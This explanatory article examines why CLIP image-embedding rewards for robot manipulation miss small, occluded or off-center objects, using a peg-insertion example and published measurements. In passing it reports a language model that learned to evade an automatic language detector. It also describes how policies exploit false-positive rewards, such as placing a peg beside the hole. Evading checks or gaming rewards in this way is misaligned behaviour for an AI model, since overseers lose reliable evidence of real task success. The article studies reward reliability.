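# Small Objects, Occlusion and Viewpoint in Image-Embedding Rewards for Robot Manipulation

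## How a camera image becomes a single reward number

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. A policy, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, tries actions. A reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that lead to more reward over time. In manipulation, where an arm picks up, places, opens or assembles things, the score has to reflect whether the object ended up where it should be. This is easy to compute in a simulator, which holds the exact position of every object, but on a real table someone has to measure those positions.

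Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, list ways robotics groups had obtained that measurement. Some fixed a motion sensor to a door handle to detect whether the door was open. Others put the objects on scales, stuck motion-capture markers on them, or had a second arm hold the object so that its position could be worked out from the gripper's. Few of these methods work for rope, cloth or food, and every new task needs its own instruments.

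An image-text reward compares a camera image with a sentence that describes the goal. An encoder turns both into vectors, and the reward is the similarity of the two vectors. Most of the appeal is that nobody has to program a reward for a new task. The usual encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. According to *CLIP*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's software library, the model learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts collected from the internet.

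In one example task, a robot arm must push a peg about 2 cm wide into a hole in a block. A fixed camera films the table at 640 by 480 pixels, and the peg is 15 pixels wide in the image. The goal text is "a peg inserted in a hole", and the task succeeds when the peg is standing in the hole. The main concern with this reward is a near miss, where the peg stands upright on the block, a centimeter to one side of the hole.

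### From pixels to one vector

Preprocessing first shrinks the image. OpenAI's preprocessing code, in a copy at Hugging Face, scales the frame until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then crops it to the central square. Scaling reduces the peg's width from 15 pixels to 7, and the centimeter between success and the near miss becomes three or four pixels. The crop removes a quarter of the frame's width, an eighth on each side, so an object near the left or right edge never reaches the encoder. OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, documents an option in *image preprocessing* to squash the whole frame into the square instead, which keeps the edges but leaves the peg about 5 pixels wide.

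Next the encoder divides the square into patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, the vision transformer, for image classification. An image of height H and width W, with patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. The names of the CLIP encoders end with the patch size.

| Encoder | Patch side | Number of patches | Width of one patch at the peg's distance |
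|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 32 pixels | 49 | about 9 cm |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 pixels | 196 | about 4.6 cm |
| ViT-L/14 | 14 pixels | 256 | 4 cm |

In ViT-B/32, then, the peg and the hole can easily be in the same patch, whether or not the peg is in the hole. A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a patch token, a vector of 768 numbers in the "B" models and 1,024 in the "L" model. A 32×32-pixel patch has 3,072 color values, so this step compresses the patch fourfold in ViT-B/32, but not in ViT-L/14, whose patches have only 588 values each. The encoder adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that marks where in the image the patch came from.

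The vision transformer also adds a class token that belongs to no patch. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and receives information about the picture only through attention. In each attention layer, the model computes a set of weights for each token over all the tokens, then adds a mixture of their contents to that token in those proportions. ViT-B/32 has 12 such layers and ViT-L/14 has 24. A patch that gets little weight from the class token can still contribute indirectly, through other patch tokens that picked up its content in an earlier layer.

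After the last layer, CLIP keeps the class token and drops the patch tokens. (Some other encoders average the patch tokens, which also leaves one vector.) A final linear projection then maps the class token to the pooled embedding, which has the same length as the text vectors, 512 numbers in ViT-B/32. The square input image had 150,528 color values, and no later step can use information about the peg that is missing from those 512 numbers.

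The goal sentence goes through a text encoder of its own and comes out as a vector of the same length. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, write the basic reward as the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$R(s) = \frac{g \cdot v(s)}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert v(s) \rVert}$$

Here v(s) is the pooled embedding of the camera image in state s, and g is the embedding of the goal text. The text does not change during training, so the software computes g once but computes v(s) for every image.

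Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but in practice the values fall in a narrow band. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports the average similarity between images and their correct captions for Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to long texts. It was 0.308 with the full caption and 0.320 with only the opening summary sentence. The gaps between right and wrong captions are also small. In the Hugging Face documentation's worked example, ViT-B/32 gives a photograph a probability of 99.5% for "a photo of a cat" and 0.5% for "a photo of a dog". The released model multiplies cosines by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so these probabilities correspond to a cosine gap of about 0.05. The narrow band is not a problem in itself, because an engineer can rescale the reward, but rescaling also magnifies score changes unrelated to the task. The change caused by the peg shifting a few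 pixels has to be distinguishable from them.

*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a variant that subtracts the image embedding at the start of the episode from the current one. The reward is the dot product of this change and the difference between the embeddings of the goal text and a text describing the opposite action, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave". This worked reasonably well as a pretraining signal before the robot learned to pick up a cup in simulation. The subtraction removes what stays constant in the scene, but it cannot recover a detail missing from both image embeddings.

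### Why the training objective lets small differences go

Whether the pooled embedding records the position of a peg depends on what CLIP's training pushed it to record. CLIP trains contrastively: it takes a batch of B images with their captions and adjusts the encoders so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the others. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) writes the loss in a form that makes this plain. For image x_i with caption y_i, the part that compares captions is

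$$\ell_i = \log \sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\left(\frac{f(x_i, y_j) - f(x_i, y_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

where f is the similarity score and τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. A matching term compares images for a given caption. Only differences between a wrong pair's score and the right pair's score enter. Once every wrong caption in the batch scores far below the right one, the loss is close to zero, and nothing pushes the encoder to record anything more about the image.

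How much detail an image embedding has to record depends on what else is in the training batch. Suppose a batch contains one picture of a robot arm with a peg, among thousands of pictures of dogs, beaches and kitchens. "Robot arm" is enough to find the caption. The position of the peg would be needed only if the batch also held a picture of the peg beside the hole, with a caption that mentioned it. *Synthesize, Diagnose, and Optimize* (2023) attributes the poor results of such models on fine-grained tests to random batches, whose items differ so much that nouns and object categories are enough to match them. *SuperCLIP* (2025) notes that rare concepts seldom land in the same batch unless the batch is enormous.

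Captions are also short, and two people describe the same picture differently. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a photograph with two captions, "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and a car on a street". Both captions mention boats and a car, but only the first gives the car's color, so an image vector that encodes the color cannot align perfectly with the second. They call a representation minimally sufficient when it holds everything the image shares with the caption and as little else as possible, and they argue that contrastive training tends toward such representations.

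To test how far the drift can go, they added meaningless identifiers to images and captions that made it easy to match each pair, then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model from scratch on the altered data. Both models came to rely mainly on the identifiers and neglected the content of the pictures. Two known remedies only partly helped. The experiment shows that the training objective allows a model to lose real content whenever something easier tells the pairs apart. It does not measure how much content ordinary CLIP has lost, because the identifiers were artificial.

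More detailed captions alone have not solved this problem. SuperCLIP reports that CLIP models performed worse when richer, rewritten captions entirely replaced the originals, and *SmartCLIP* (2025) cites a drop in text-to-image retrieval accuracy from 84.2 to 74.1 on a standard photograph collection after a switch to longer captions. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), however, compared training methods and found that contrastive training made visual features better at separating fine-grained categories. The results are compatible because captions include the names of fine-grained categories, while web captions are unlikely to mention spatial details such as a peg being a centimeter from its hole.

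### What the reward has to get right

A reward for the peg task must rank success above every near miss that the policy can reach. It should also rise as the peg gets closer to the hole, so that the policy has a signal to follow before it first succeeds. Rocamonde and colleagues found a reward that failed to provide this signal in MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car must climb a hill. The CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped on the way there, and no agent learned the task from it. After they drew realistic textures on the car and mountain and used a second, neutral text to regularize the reward, its shape followed the slope of the hill, and agents succeeded every time with most settings.

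For the peg, it may not be enough for the reward to score an inserted peg slightly above one lying beside the hole, because training maximizes the sum of rewards over an episode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts 100 steps and that moving to the block takes 20 steps at a reward of 0.28 per step. Setting the peg down beside the hole then earns 0.300 for each of the remaining 80 steps, for a total of 29.60. Inserting the peg instead requires another 20 steps to line it up, at 0.29 each, and then earns 0.302 for each of the last 60 steps. That total is 29.52, so the policy gets more reward by missing the hole.

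Average measures of reward quality can hide this. Rocamonde and colleagues compare a CLIP reward with human labels using the EPIC distance. For tasks with a goal state, this distance depends on the difference between the mean rewards of goal states and all other states, relative to the spread of the rewards. If most of the labeled failures show the arm nowhere near the block, a reward can do well on this measure even if it scores the near miss as high as success.

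False positives do more harm in reinforcement learning, where they are high rewards for states in which the task is not done, than in image search. Someone searching for photographs of inserted pegs can skip a wrong result, and the photographers were not trying to get a high score. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the images that the reward scores, and the algorithm steers the policy toward whatever scored highest. If one image in a thousand wrongly gets a high reward at the start of training, the robot can learn to produce such images every time.

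Lin and colleagues tested the asymmetry on a simulated arm that had to reach a point. They flipped the reward at random, in some runs from failure to success and in others from success to failure. The arm still learned when the reward missed a very large share of its successes, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose. Random errors are, if anything, easier to learn from because they give no particular wrong state a lasting advantage, whereas an encoder that cannot distinguish a peg beside the hole from a peg inside it makes the same mistake on every visit. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which studies agents that follow written instructions, also concludes that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

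False negatives are tolerable only up to a point. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied language models trained with an automatic checker that rejected every answer in English. Training started slowly but recovered, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and another learned to evade the language detector. The paper also notes that a model can't learn anything in a domain where the checker rejects every answer. Similarly, a peg-insertion reward that misses half of the successes slows training, but if it misses all of them, say because the gripper always covers the hole, the policy gets no signal from which to learn insertion.

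*VLAW* (2026) describes a robot-learning system that uses a model to judge, yes or no, whether a video shows success. The system counts a "yes" only when the model gives it a probability above 0.8, because accepting every "yes" let through too many failures. An image-text reward can also have a threshold, but this helps only if near misses score below it.

### Poses that fill the frame

The best-known early success of this kind of reward involved humanoid poses rather than manipulation. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with a CLIP reward and one-sentence descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers watched 100 episodes for each of eight poses and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits all reached 100%. Hands on hips reached 64%,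 while standing on one leg and crossed arms scored 0%. The researchers also compared four sizes of CLIP model on kneeling. Only the largest produced a policy that worked, and the other three scored 0%.

These results made the method look promising. They are also some evidence that the reward holds up under optimization, since the policies had every opportunity to exploit it. But a kneeling humanoid is an easy case for a pooled embedding. The body fills much of the image, nothing blocks the camera's view of the knees, and kneeling changes many patches at once. The word "kneeling" is also one that people use in photo captions.

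The failed poses are more like the peg problem. The failure to stand on one leg is weak evidence about CLIP, because the humanoid's round feet may make that pose physically impossible. But crossed arms and hands on hips look much like plain standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that the CLIP models of the time could not distinguish such poses. An arm crossed over the chest is far larger in the image than a peg 7 pixels wide. Their review of earlier work also describes difficulties with manipulation. One group had only limited success with goals given in words, and another got a CLIP reward to work after fine-tuning the image encoder on robot data made for the purpose.

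## Why small objects barely move the score

Dilution is the usual explanation for why an image-text reward barely responds to a peg, but not all of its premises are true of CLIP. According to this explanation, the peg changes one patch, and the change shrinks when the pooled embedding combines all the patches.

### The dilution argument

Suppose that the pooled embedding v is a weighted sum of N patch tokens z₁ to z_N:

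$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i z_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i = 1$$

If the scene changes only in patch k, and the token there changes by d, then v changes by a_k d. An encoder that averages its N tokens weights each by 1/N. With the 49 patches of ViT-B/32, v therefore changes by d/49, or about 2% of d.

A moving arm changes ten patches or more. If ten tokens each change as much as the peg's token, and all in the same direction, the arm moves v by 10/49 of d, ten times as far as the peg does. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the arm moves v by closer to √10/49 of d, about three times as far as the peg does.

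Even this estimate overstates the peg's effect, because it assumes that the peg changes its patch as much as the arm changes each of its own. The end of the peg, where success and the near miss differ most, covers about 7 by 7 pixels, or 5% of the 1,024 pixels in a 32-pixel patch. If the token changes in proportion to the pixels, v moves by 5% of 1/49, which is one part in 1,024. This is also the relative object size of the peg's end, about 0.1% of the image.

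For a small change δv in the embedding, the cosine reward changes by approximately

$$\delta R \approx \frac{(\hat{g} - R\,\hat{v}) \cdot \delta v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where the hats mark vectors scaled to length 1. The term in brackets is a direction with length √(1−R²), about 0.95 when R is 0.3. A shift of one part in 1,024 in v can therefore change the reward by 0.001 at most, and only if it points exactly along that direction. The gap between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example was about 0.05. The arm's movement also counts only as far as it points along that direction, so in principle a large irrelevant movement could leave the reward alone, but nothing in CLIP's training ensures that it does.

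### Which premises hold up

CLIP uses the class token rather than an average of the patches, and the class token's attention weights depend on the image and can be very unequal. If half the weight went to the patch with the peg, dilution would hardly matter. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered scenes from 72 kinds of everyday object and added up the class token's attention to each object in 8,000 images with one large and two small objects. The large object received more attention, but equal weights would have produced the same result because a large object covers more patches. The measurement is therefore consistent with the dilution argument, but it does not show whether a patch with a small object gets more or less than an equal share.

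The tokens also exchange information in every attention layer, so a change at the peg does not stay in one patch. This exchange could strengthen or weaken the change, and we cannot determine which from the algebra.

Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resolution*, isolated the effect of an object's share of the image by pasting the same cutout, with its pixels unchanged, onto gray canvases of increasing size, until it covered only 1/36 of the area. They then compared the vectors from DINOv3-L, an encoder trained on images without captions. At the largest difference in canvas size, the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same object fell to 0.77. An object's share of the image can therefore change the vector even without clutter or loss of detail. But if the encoder had simply averaged over the image, the vector for the largest canvas would have been 35/36 background.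 The similarity of 0.77 suggests that DINOv3-L gives an object much more weight than its share of the area when the rest of the image is empty, although some of that similarity may be common to all the images in the test.

The argument also leaves out the loss of pixels, which makes an object far from the camera blurrier as well as smaller in the frame. Meivar and colleagues separated the effects of size and blur using 3,021 computer-generated objects, each rendered at five distances. Each encoder had to find the picture of the same object taken from another distance. They then cropped both pictures so that the object filled the frame, which removed the difference in size but not the blur. For nine of the 12 encoders, at most a fifth of the failures remained. For CLIP's large model 41% remained, and for SigLIP 2, a related image-text model, 56% did.

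These tests matched images with images, so the percentages may not carry over to a reward that compares an image with a sentence. The results still suggest that dilution only partly explains why CLIP handles small objects poorly. Both effects apply to the peg, because preprocessing also halves its width.

### Absent or swamped

A small shift in the embedding can still be useful. If inserting a peg always moves the embedding in the same direction, and little else does, a classifier trained on labeled images can find that direction and detect even a very small shift. The cosine reward cannot be fitted to the images in this way, because the goal text fixes the direction it measures.

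So a reward can fail to reflect the peg's position for two reasons. The pooled embedding may not contain that information, in which case only a different image or encoder will help. Or the embedding may contain it, but everything else that changes in the image has a much larger effect on the cosine similarity. In that case, a better way of reading the same vector could be enough.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found an example of information that is in CLIP's image vector but that the cosine does not use. They tested CLIP on simple scenes with two colored shapes and two captions, one correct and one with the colors swapped. The correct caption had the higher cosine 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. They then trained linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the vector's numbers,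 to identify which of eight colors a given shape had from the image vector alone. The probes were right 96% of the time on combinations of shape and color absent from their training data. A linear transformation of the text vectors also improved the matching, without any change to the image encoder.

This helps a robotics engineer only when the objects are reasonably large. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* reports a similar test with one large and one small object in each image. A linear classifier on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 vectors correctly identified the large object in 99.8% of the images and the small one in 36%. Across eight image-text models, accuracy for the small object ranged from 26% to 42%. Random guesses among the 72 categories would be right about 1.4% of the time, so the vectors do contain some information about the small object, but in most images the classifier could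 not identify its category.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a classifier with more training data might have succeeded. In the same supplement's tests on scenes with two geometric shapes instead of everyday objects, the ViT-B/32 classifier never identified the small shape and identified the large one only 62% of the time. It did better on every shape in scenes with three, which should be harder, so some of these low scores probably reflect the classifier and not the vector.

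An engineer can test whether the embeddings distinguish an inserted peg from a near miss by training a linear classifier on embeddings of both. If the classifier can separate new examples, the embeddings contain the needed information, but the goal text corresponds to the wrong direction in the embedding space. Otherwise, rewording the goal will not help.

### How CLIP treats small objects in image search

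Most measurements of how object size affects similarity scores come from image search, where a program ranks pictures by their similarity to a query. The image-text reward computes the same similarity, but for frames from one episode instead of a collection of photographs.

In *DetailCLIP* (not the 2025 model of the same name), Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) used photographs from LVIS, a dataset with labels for more than a thousand object categories. They formed subsets by capping the size of the largest labeled object relative to the image, then searched each subset with category names. If n images contain the category, recall@1 is the share of those images that appear in the first n results, and recall@5 is the share that appear in the first 5n.

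| Largest labeled object covers at most | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the image | 8.63% | 18.60% |
| 32% | 7.52% | 17.45% |
| 10% | 5.75% | 14.66% |
| 3.2% | 4.92% | 12.16% |
| 1% | 3.98% | 11.48% |

Recall@1 falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom. No labeled object in the bottom row is large, so competition from a bigger labeled object cannot explain the result. The end of the peg is a tenth of that row's size limit. The subsets contain different photographs and perhaps a different mix of categories, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. LVIS also lacks many labels, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so some correct results count as mistakes.

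A synthetic set, built to get complete labels, has an average of almost 14 objects per scene from 138 categories. On this set, the whole-image vector from CLIP's ViT-B/32 reached recall@1 of 10.6%, recall@3 of 29.6% and recall@5 of 49.5%. Random picks would get about 10%, 30% and 50% by the published definition of recall, because each category appears in about a tenth of the scenes. If the definition and the object counts are right, the whole-image vector was little or no better than chance at finding a named object in these crowded scenes. The same encoder reached recall@1 of 22.6% when it searched 166 crops of each image, so it could recognize many of the objects once they were larger.

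They also report recall@1 of 4.4% for small objects and 13.6% for large ones, which fits the dilution argument, but recall@5 was slightly higher for small objects, 30.3% against 28.7%. The two sets may well have different chance levels, so neither comparison is much evidence either way.

*Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) found the same general pattern in real photographs. It sorted images into five groups by the size of the target object and concluded that whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 work well for big objects but not for small ones. SORCE-1K, an image-search benchmark built to test this weakness, pairs 1,023 cluttered images with descriptions of small objects. The targets usually cover less than 10% of the image, according to *ObjEmbed* (2026), and the peg is tiny by that standard. *SORCE* (2025) tried extracting five whole-image vectors per picture, using five near-synonyms of "summarize"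 as prompts, and found a negligible improvement over one.

When an image holds several objects, CLIP's vector mostly reflects the largest. Abbasi and colleagues compared vectors of four-object scenes with vectors of single objects and recorded which object matched best. The large object matched best in 65% of cases for OpenAI's CLIP and in 85% for a version trained on the LAION dataset. The figures for OpenAI's model are all multiples of 1/23, so they may come from very few images.

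Their test on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, is closer to a reward because it compares images with words. In photographs with four objects, the smaller the object, the less often its name was the best match: 51% of the time for the largest, then 25%, 14% and 10% for the next three. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) shows that an object's position in the frame also matters.

The wording of the goal can further reduce a small object's effect on the score. In the same study, OpenAI's CLIP chose the correct caption over one naming an absent object 99.6% of the time when the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with the absent object. Accuracy fell to 52% when each came last in its caption. Abbasi and colleagues trace this to training captions, which tend to mention the largest object early. A goal such as "a robot arm at a table with a peg in a hole" may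 therefore weaken the peg's effect in two ways, since the arm is the largest object in the image and is also mentioned first.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, tested how well CLIP identifies every object category in COCO photographs. It scored 36.9% in mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks the categories that are present above those that are not. They had expected 65.8%, based on how often its top guess was right. They conclude that CLIP concentrates on the most prominent object and treats the rest as context. In a typical frame from a robot's camera, the arm is both prominent and large, though prominent objects are not always large.

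### Reward-Zero

These studies concern photographs and rendered scenes without a robot. In March 2026, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, tested a CLIP reward on frames from robot tasks, including a peg of the same size as the one in the running example. Their method gives each state s a potential, a number that should rise as the task progresses:

$$\Phi(s) = \alpha \, \mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(s), f_T(g)\big) - (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(s), f_I(s_0)\big)$$

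Here f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders, sim is cosine similarity, g is the goal text, s₀ is the first frame of the episode, and α is 0.7. The first term is the ordinary image-text reward, and the second penalizes still resembling the starting scene.

The penalty is largest in the first frame, where the image is compared with itself, and any visible change reduces it, whether the robot inserts the peg or knocks it off the table. If the similarity to the first frame drops from 1 to 0.9, the potential rises by 0.03. The similarity to the goal text would have to rise by 0.043, nearly the whole gap between "cat" and "dog", to have the same effect. By the dilution argument, most of the change since the first frame will come from the arm.

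The full reward adds a bonus that grows as the potential passes a threshold, 0.7 by default. This threshold makes sense for an earlier formula in the paper, which compares two texts, but it seems too high for CLIP's image-text cosines. At a typical cosine of 0.3, the first term of the potential is only 0.21, so unless the software rescales the similarities, the bonus stays close to zero even when the task is done.

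Before training any robot, they checked whether the potential rises during successful episodes. They took six episodes from ManiSkill, a robotics simulator: two of opening a drawer, and one each of pushing a cube, stacking cubes, inserting a peg, and walking a four-legged robot to a target. They used four frames from each episode, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion, which gives 18 steps between consecutive frames. A step counts as correct if its reward exceeds 0.001, which happens to be the most that the end of the peg could contribute in the rough calculation above.

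The alternative was a caption pipeline. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images, described each frame in words, and a text encoder compared the description with the goal. The pipeline was tested with three prompts.

| Method | Correct steps | Start-to-finish rise | Episodes that rise throughout | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with penalty | 13 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | about 5 ms |
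| Captions, describing progress toward the goal | 12 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | about 2 s |
| Captions, without seeing the goal | 12 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | about 2 s |
| Captions, listing only completed actions | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | about 2 s |

The last prompt failed because it offered the model a safe answer, "No actions completed", which it gave for every frame. The other captions were more worrying because they sometimes described a peg as "partially inserted" while it lay on the table at the start of the episode. A robot in training could collect rewards for such a false positive without touching the peg.

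*Reward-Zero* presents the result as a win for CLIP. CLIP is faster, but the difference in accuracy is only one step out of 18. A 95% confidence interval for CLIP's success rate runs from about 49% to 88%, and coin flips would get 13 or more steps right about one time in 20. Even these figures assume that the steps are independent, although neighboring steps share a frame.

The penalty makes the result harder still to interpret. A score that is lowest in the first frame and random after that would always rise from start to finish, so it would get 6 out of 6 on that test. It would also get the first step of every episode right, plus half of the other 12 on average, for a total of 12 out of 18. On average, one episode in six would rise at every step. CLIP with the penalty did only slightly better than this on correct steps and on episodes that rise throughout. Random scores without the penalty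 would average nine correct steps, so the 12 that the caption pipelines got without it are arguably more impressive. Testing CLIP without the penalty would show how much the goal text contributes, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

The results for individual tasks are more informative than the totals. The potential rose strongly for the drawer and the walking robot, where a large part of the image changes, but its range was smaller for peg insertion and cube stacking. Zhang and colleagues note that the peg fits inside a single patch of ViT-B/32. This pattern is expected from the dilution argument, but with one episode per task it could also have other causes, such as the camera angle or the color of the peg.

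All six episodes were successes, so the test cannot show whether the potential ranks a peg in the hole above one that ended up beside it. The reinforcement learning results don't show this either. The paper says the method helps with manipulation, but the training comparison it describes in detail is for the four-legged robot walking to a target, where the CLIP signal supplemented a hand-written reward.

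### Would smaller patches help?

For tasks with small objects, *Reward-Zero* suggests encoders with smaller patches, such as ViT-B/16, though its experiments used only ViT-B/32. Under plain averaging, smaller patches don't increase a small object's share of the embedding. The 7-by-7-pixel end of the peg fills 19% of a 16-pixel patch, compared with 5% of a 32-pixel patch, but the image then has 196 patches instead of 49, so the peg end's share is one part in 1,024 either way.

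Any benefit from smaller patches has to come from the parts of the encoder that the averaging argument leaves out. The first step of ViT-B/32 compresses each patch fourfold. A 16-pixel patch has only 768 color values, the same number of values as its token, so the encoder need not lose any information at that step. The class token may also single out a token more easily when its patch covers less of the table. Smaller patches might therefore keep information about the peg in the embedding, but they don't restore the pixels lost in preprocessing or align the goal text with the right direction in the embedding.

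The available comparisons of patch size give mixed results. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* covers OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which uses smaller patches, and its ViT-B/32. With two everyday objects in the scene, a linear classifier named the small one in 41% of images with ViT-L/14 and 36% with ViT-B/32. With five objects, ViT-L/14 did worse, scoring 15% to 20% depending on the object, compared with 18% to 23% for ViT-B/32. ViT-L/14 is also a much bigger model, which ought to have given it an advantage.

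On the crowded synthetic scenes from *DetailCLIP*, whole-image recall@1 was 10.6% for ViT-B/32, 8.5% for ViT-B/16 and 13.8% for ViT-L/14. The ViT-B/16 model came from a different project, SLIP, so patch size may not explain its lower score. A fair test would need two encoders that differ only in patch size, and frames that include near misses.

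## Objects away from the center of the image

CLIP recognizes an object less reliably near the edge of an image than in the middle. This center bias is a separate problem from small size. Moving a peg from the center of the frame to a corner doesn't change its share of the image, so the dilution argument, with equal weights for all patches, can't explain the bias.

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* by Chew, Huang and colleagues tests for center bias with photographs from the What'sUp dataset. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) introduced the dataset in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* to test whether models can tell "left of" from "right of". They photographed household objects on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table or chair, using a tripod and keeping little else in view.

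Chew and colleagues gave the models an easier task, which was to identify what is in an image. Each model chose from four captions. One named the object, one named the furniture, one named both, and one named something else in about as many words as the correct caption. Only the caption naming both is correct, so random guessing would score 25%. The 105 photographs with the object on the furniture form the center group, because those objects are close to the center of the image, at an average distance of 6% of the diagonal. The other 313 photographs form the off-center group, where the average distance is 19% for objects under the furniture and about 27% for objects beside it.

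| Model | Center | Off-center | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 17.5 |
| DetailCLIP (the 2025 model) | 28.6% | 6.4% | 22.2 |
| SigLIP, 512-pixel input | 97.1% | 69.6% | 27.5 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 31.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 41.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 55.2 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 89.5% | 33.5% | 56.0 |

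All 17 models in the comparison did worse on the off-center group. Neither a larger model nor a sharper input reliably closed the gap. DetailCLIP had one of the smaller gaps, but only because it performed close to chance even on central objects.

Some off-center scores are well below 25%, so the model consistently ranked a wrong caption first. In one published example, CLIP's top caption was "a pot and a chair" when the pot was in the middle and "a chair" when the pot was off to the side. A robot reward could fail in the same way by registering the arm but missing an object off to the side.

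The two groups differ in more than position. For example, an object under a chair may be partly hidden. Chew and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for four models without the "under" photographs, and the gaps stayed similar, at 30.0 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 13.8 for its ViT-L/14. But an object on a table also looks different from one on the floor beside it, and the effect of that difference can't be separated from the effect of position in these photographs.

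### Position with size held fixed

To isolate the effect of position, Chew and colleagues built a set of synthetic images called GRID. They took small pictures from three standard collections (everyday objects and animals, clothes, and food), with ten classes from each collection and 100 pictures per class. They pasted each picture onto a textured background twice at the same size, once in the central cell of a 7-by-7 grid and once in a random cell of the outer ring.

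With the smallest objects, one patch wide, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was right 19.1% of the time in the center and 15.7% in the outer ring. ViT-L/14 scored 30.5% and 26.0%. ViT-B/32's gap of 3.4 points is much smaller than the 31 points on What'sUp, but accuracy was low everywhere. If the model had to choose among ten classes, guessing would get 10%, and ViT-B/32 lost more than a third of its margin over guessing when objects were in the outer ring.

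Position alone probably still doesn't explain most of the What'sUp gap. GRID images contain one object on a texture, while What'sUp photographs also contain a large piece of furniture, whose name is one of the wrong answers. A model that is slightly worse at recognizing objects near the edge may therefore choose the furniture's name instead. Robot frames are more like What'sUp in this respect.

Size also mattered much more than position in *Corner Cases*, a study by Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025). They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted the objects back at three sizes, either in the center or in the top right corner. One of their models was a ViT-B initialized with CLIP's weights and fine-tuned on ImageNet. On the original backgrounds, its accuracy for central objects fell from 71.3% to 44.8% when the object's width halved from 112 to 56 pixels. Moving the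 object to the corner lowered accuracy by another 5.4 points at the smaller size, but by less than one point at the larger size. Position therefore mattered most for objects that were already hard to recognize because of their size. Even the smallest of these objects is eight times as wide as the peg in the encoder's input.

Other models also have center bias, and CLIP may have less of it than some older ones. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) moved objects covering 20% of the image over a grid of 441 positions. CLIP kept slightly more of its best accuracy across positions than an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, although the ResNet was over 10 points better on ImageNet. At the outermost positions, up to three quarters of the object was outside the image, so missing pixels caused some of the accuracy loss there.

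The bias probably arises because photographers put their subject in the middle. Fatima and colleagues found that most labeled objects in ImageNet are near the center and rarely in a corner. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) classified crops from nine positions in each image, and the central position gave the best results on all six datasets they tested. The advantage was small for ImageNet but reached about 25 points for a set of difficult photographs. A model trained on images with centered subjects can gain accuracy by favoring the center. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that position information helps a classifier only when the dataset has a position bias, which supports this account. CLIP's training images came from the internet and presumably have the same bias, but none of these studies measured it in those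 images.

### Where the off-center object gets lost

Chew and colleagues looked for the cause in two ways. They first broke the image embedding down into words with a method called SpLiCE. It starts from the text embeddings of a long list of concept words, which form the columns of a matrix C, and looks for non-negative weights w that rebuild the image embedding x from as few words as possible:

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - x \rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

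The constant λ sets the penalty for using more words. For a photograph of a dog on a table, the words with the largest weights were "table" (0.121), "desk" (0.035) and "dog" (0.034). When the dog was off to the side, the weight of "table" rose to 0.145 and "dog" was no longer among the top eight words.

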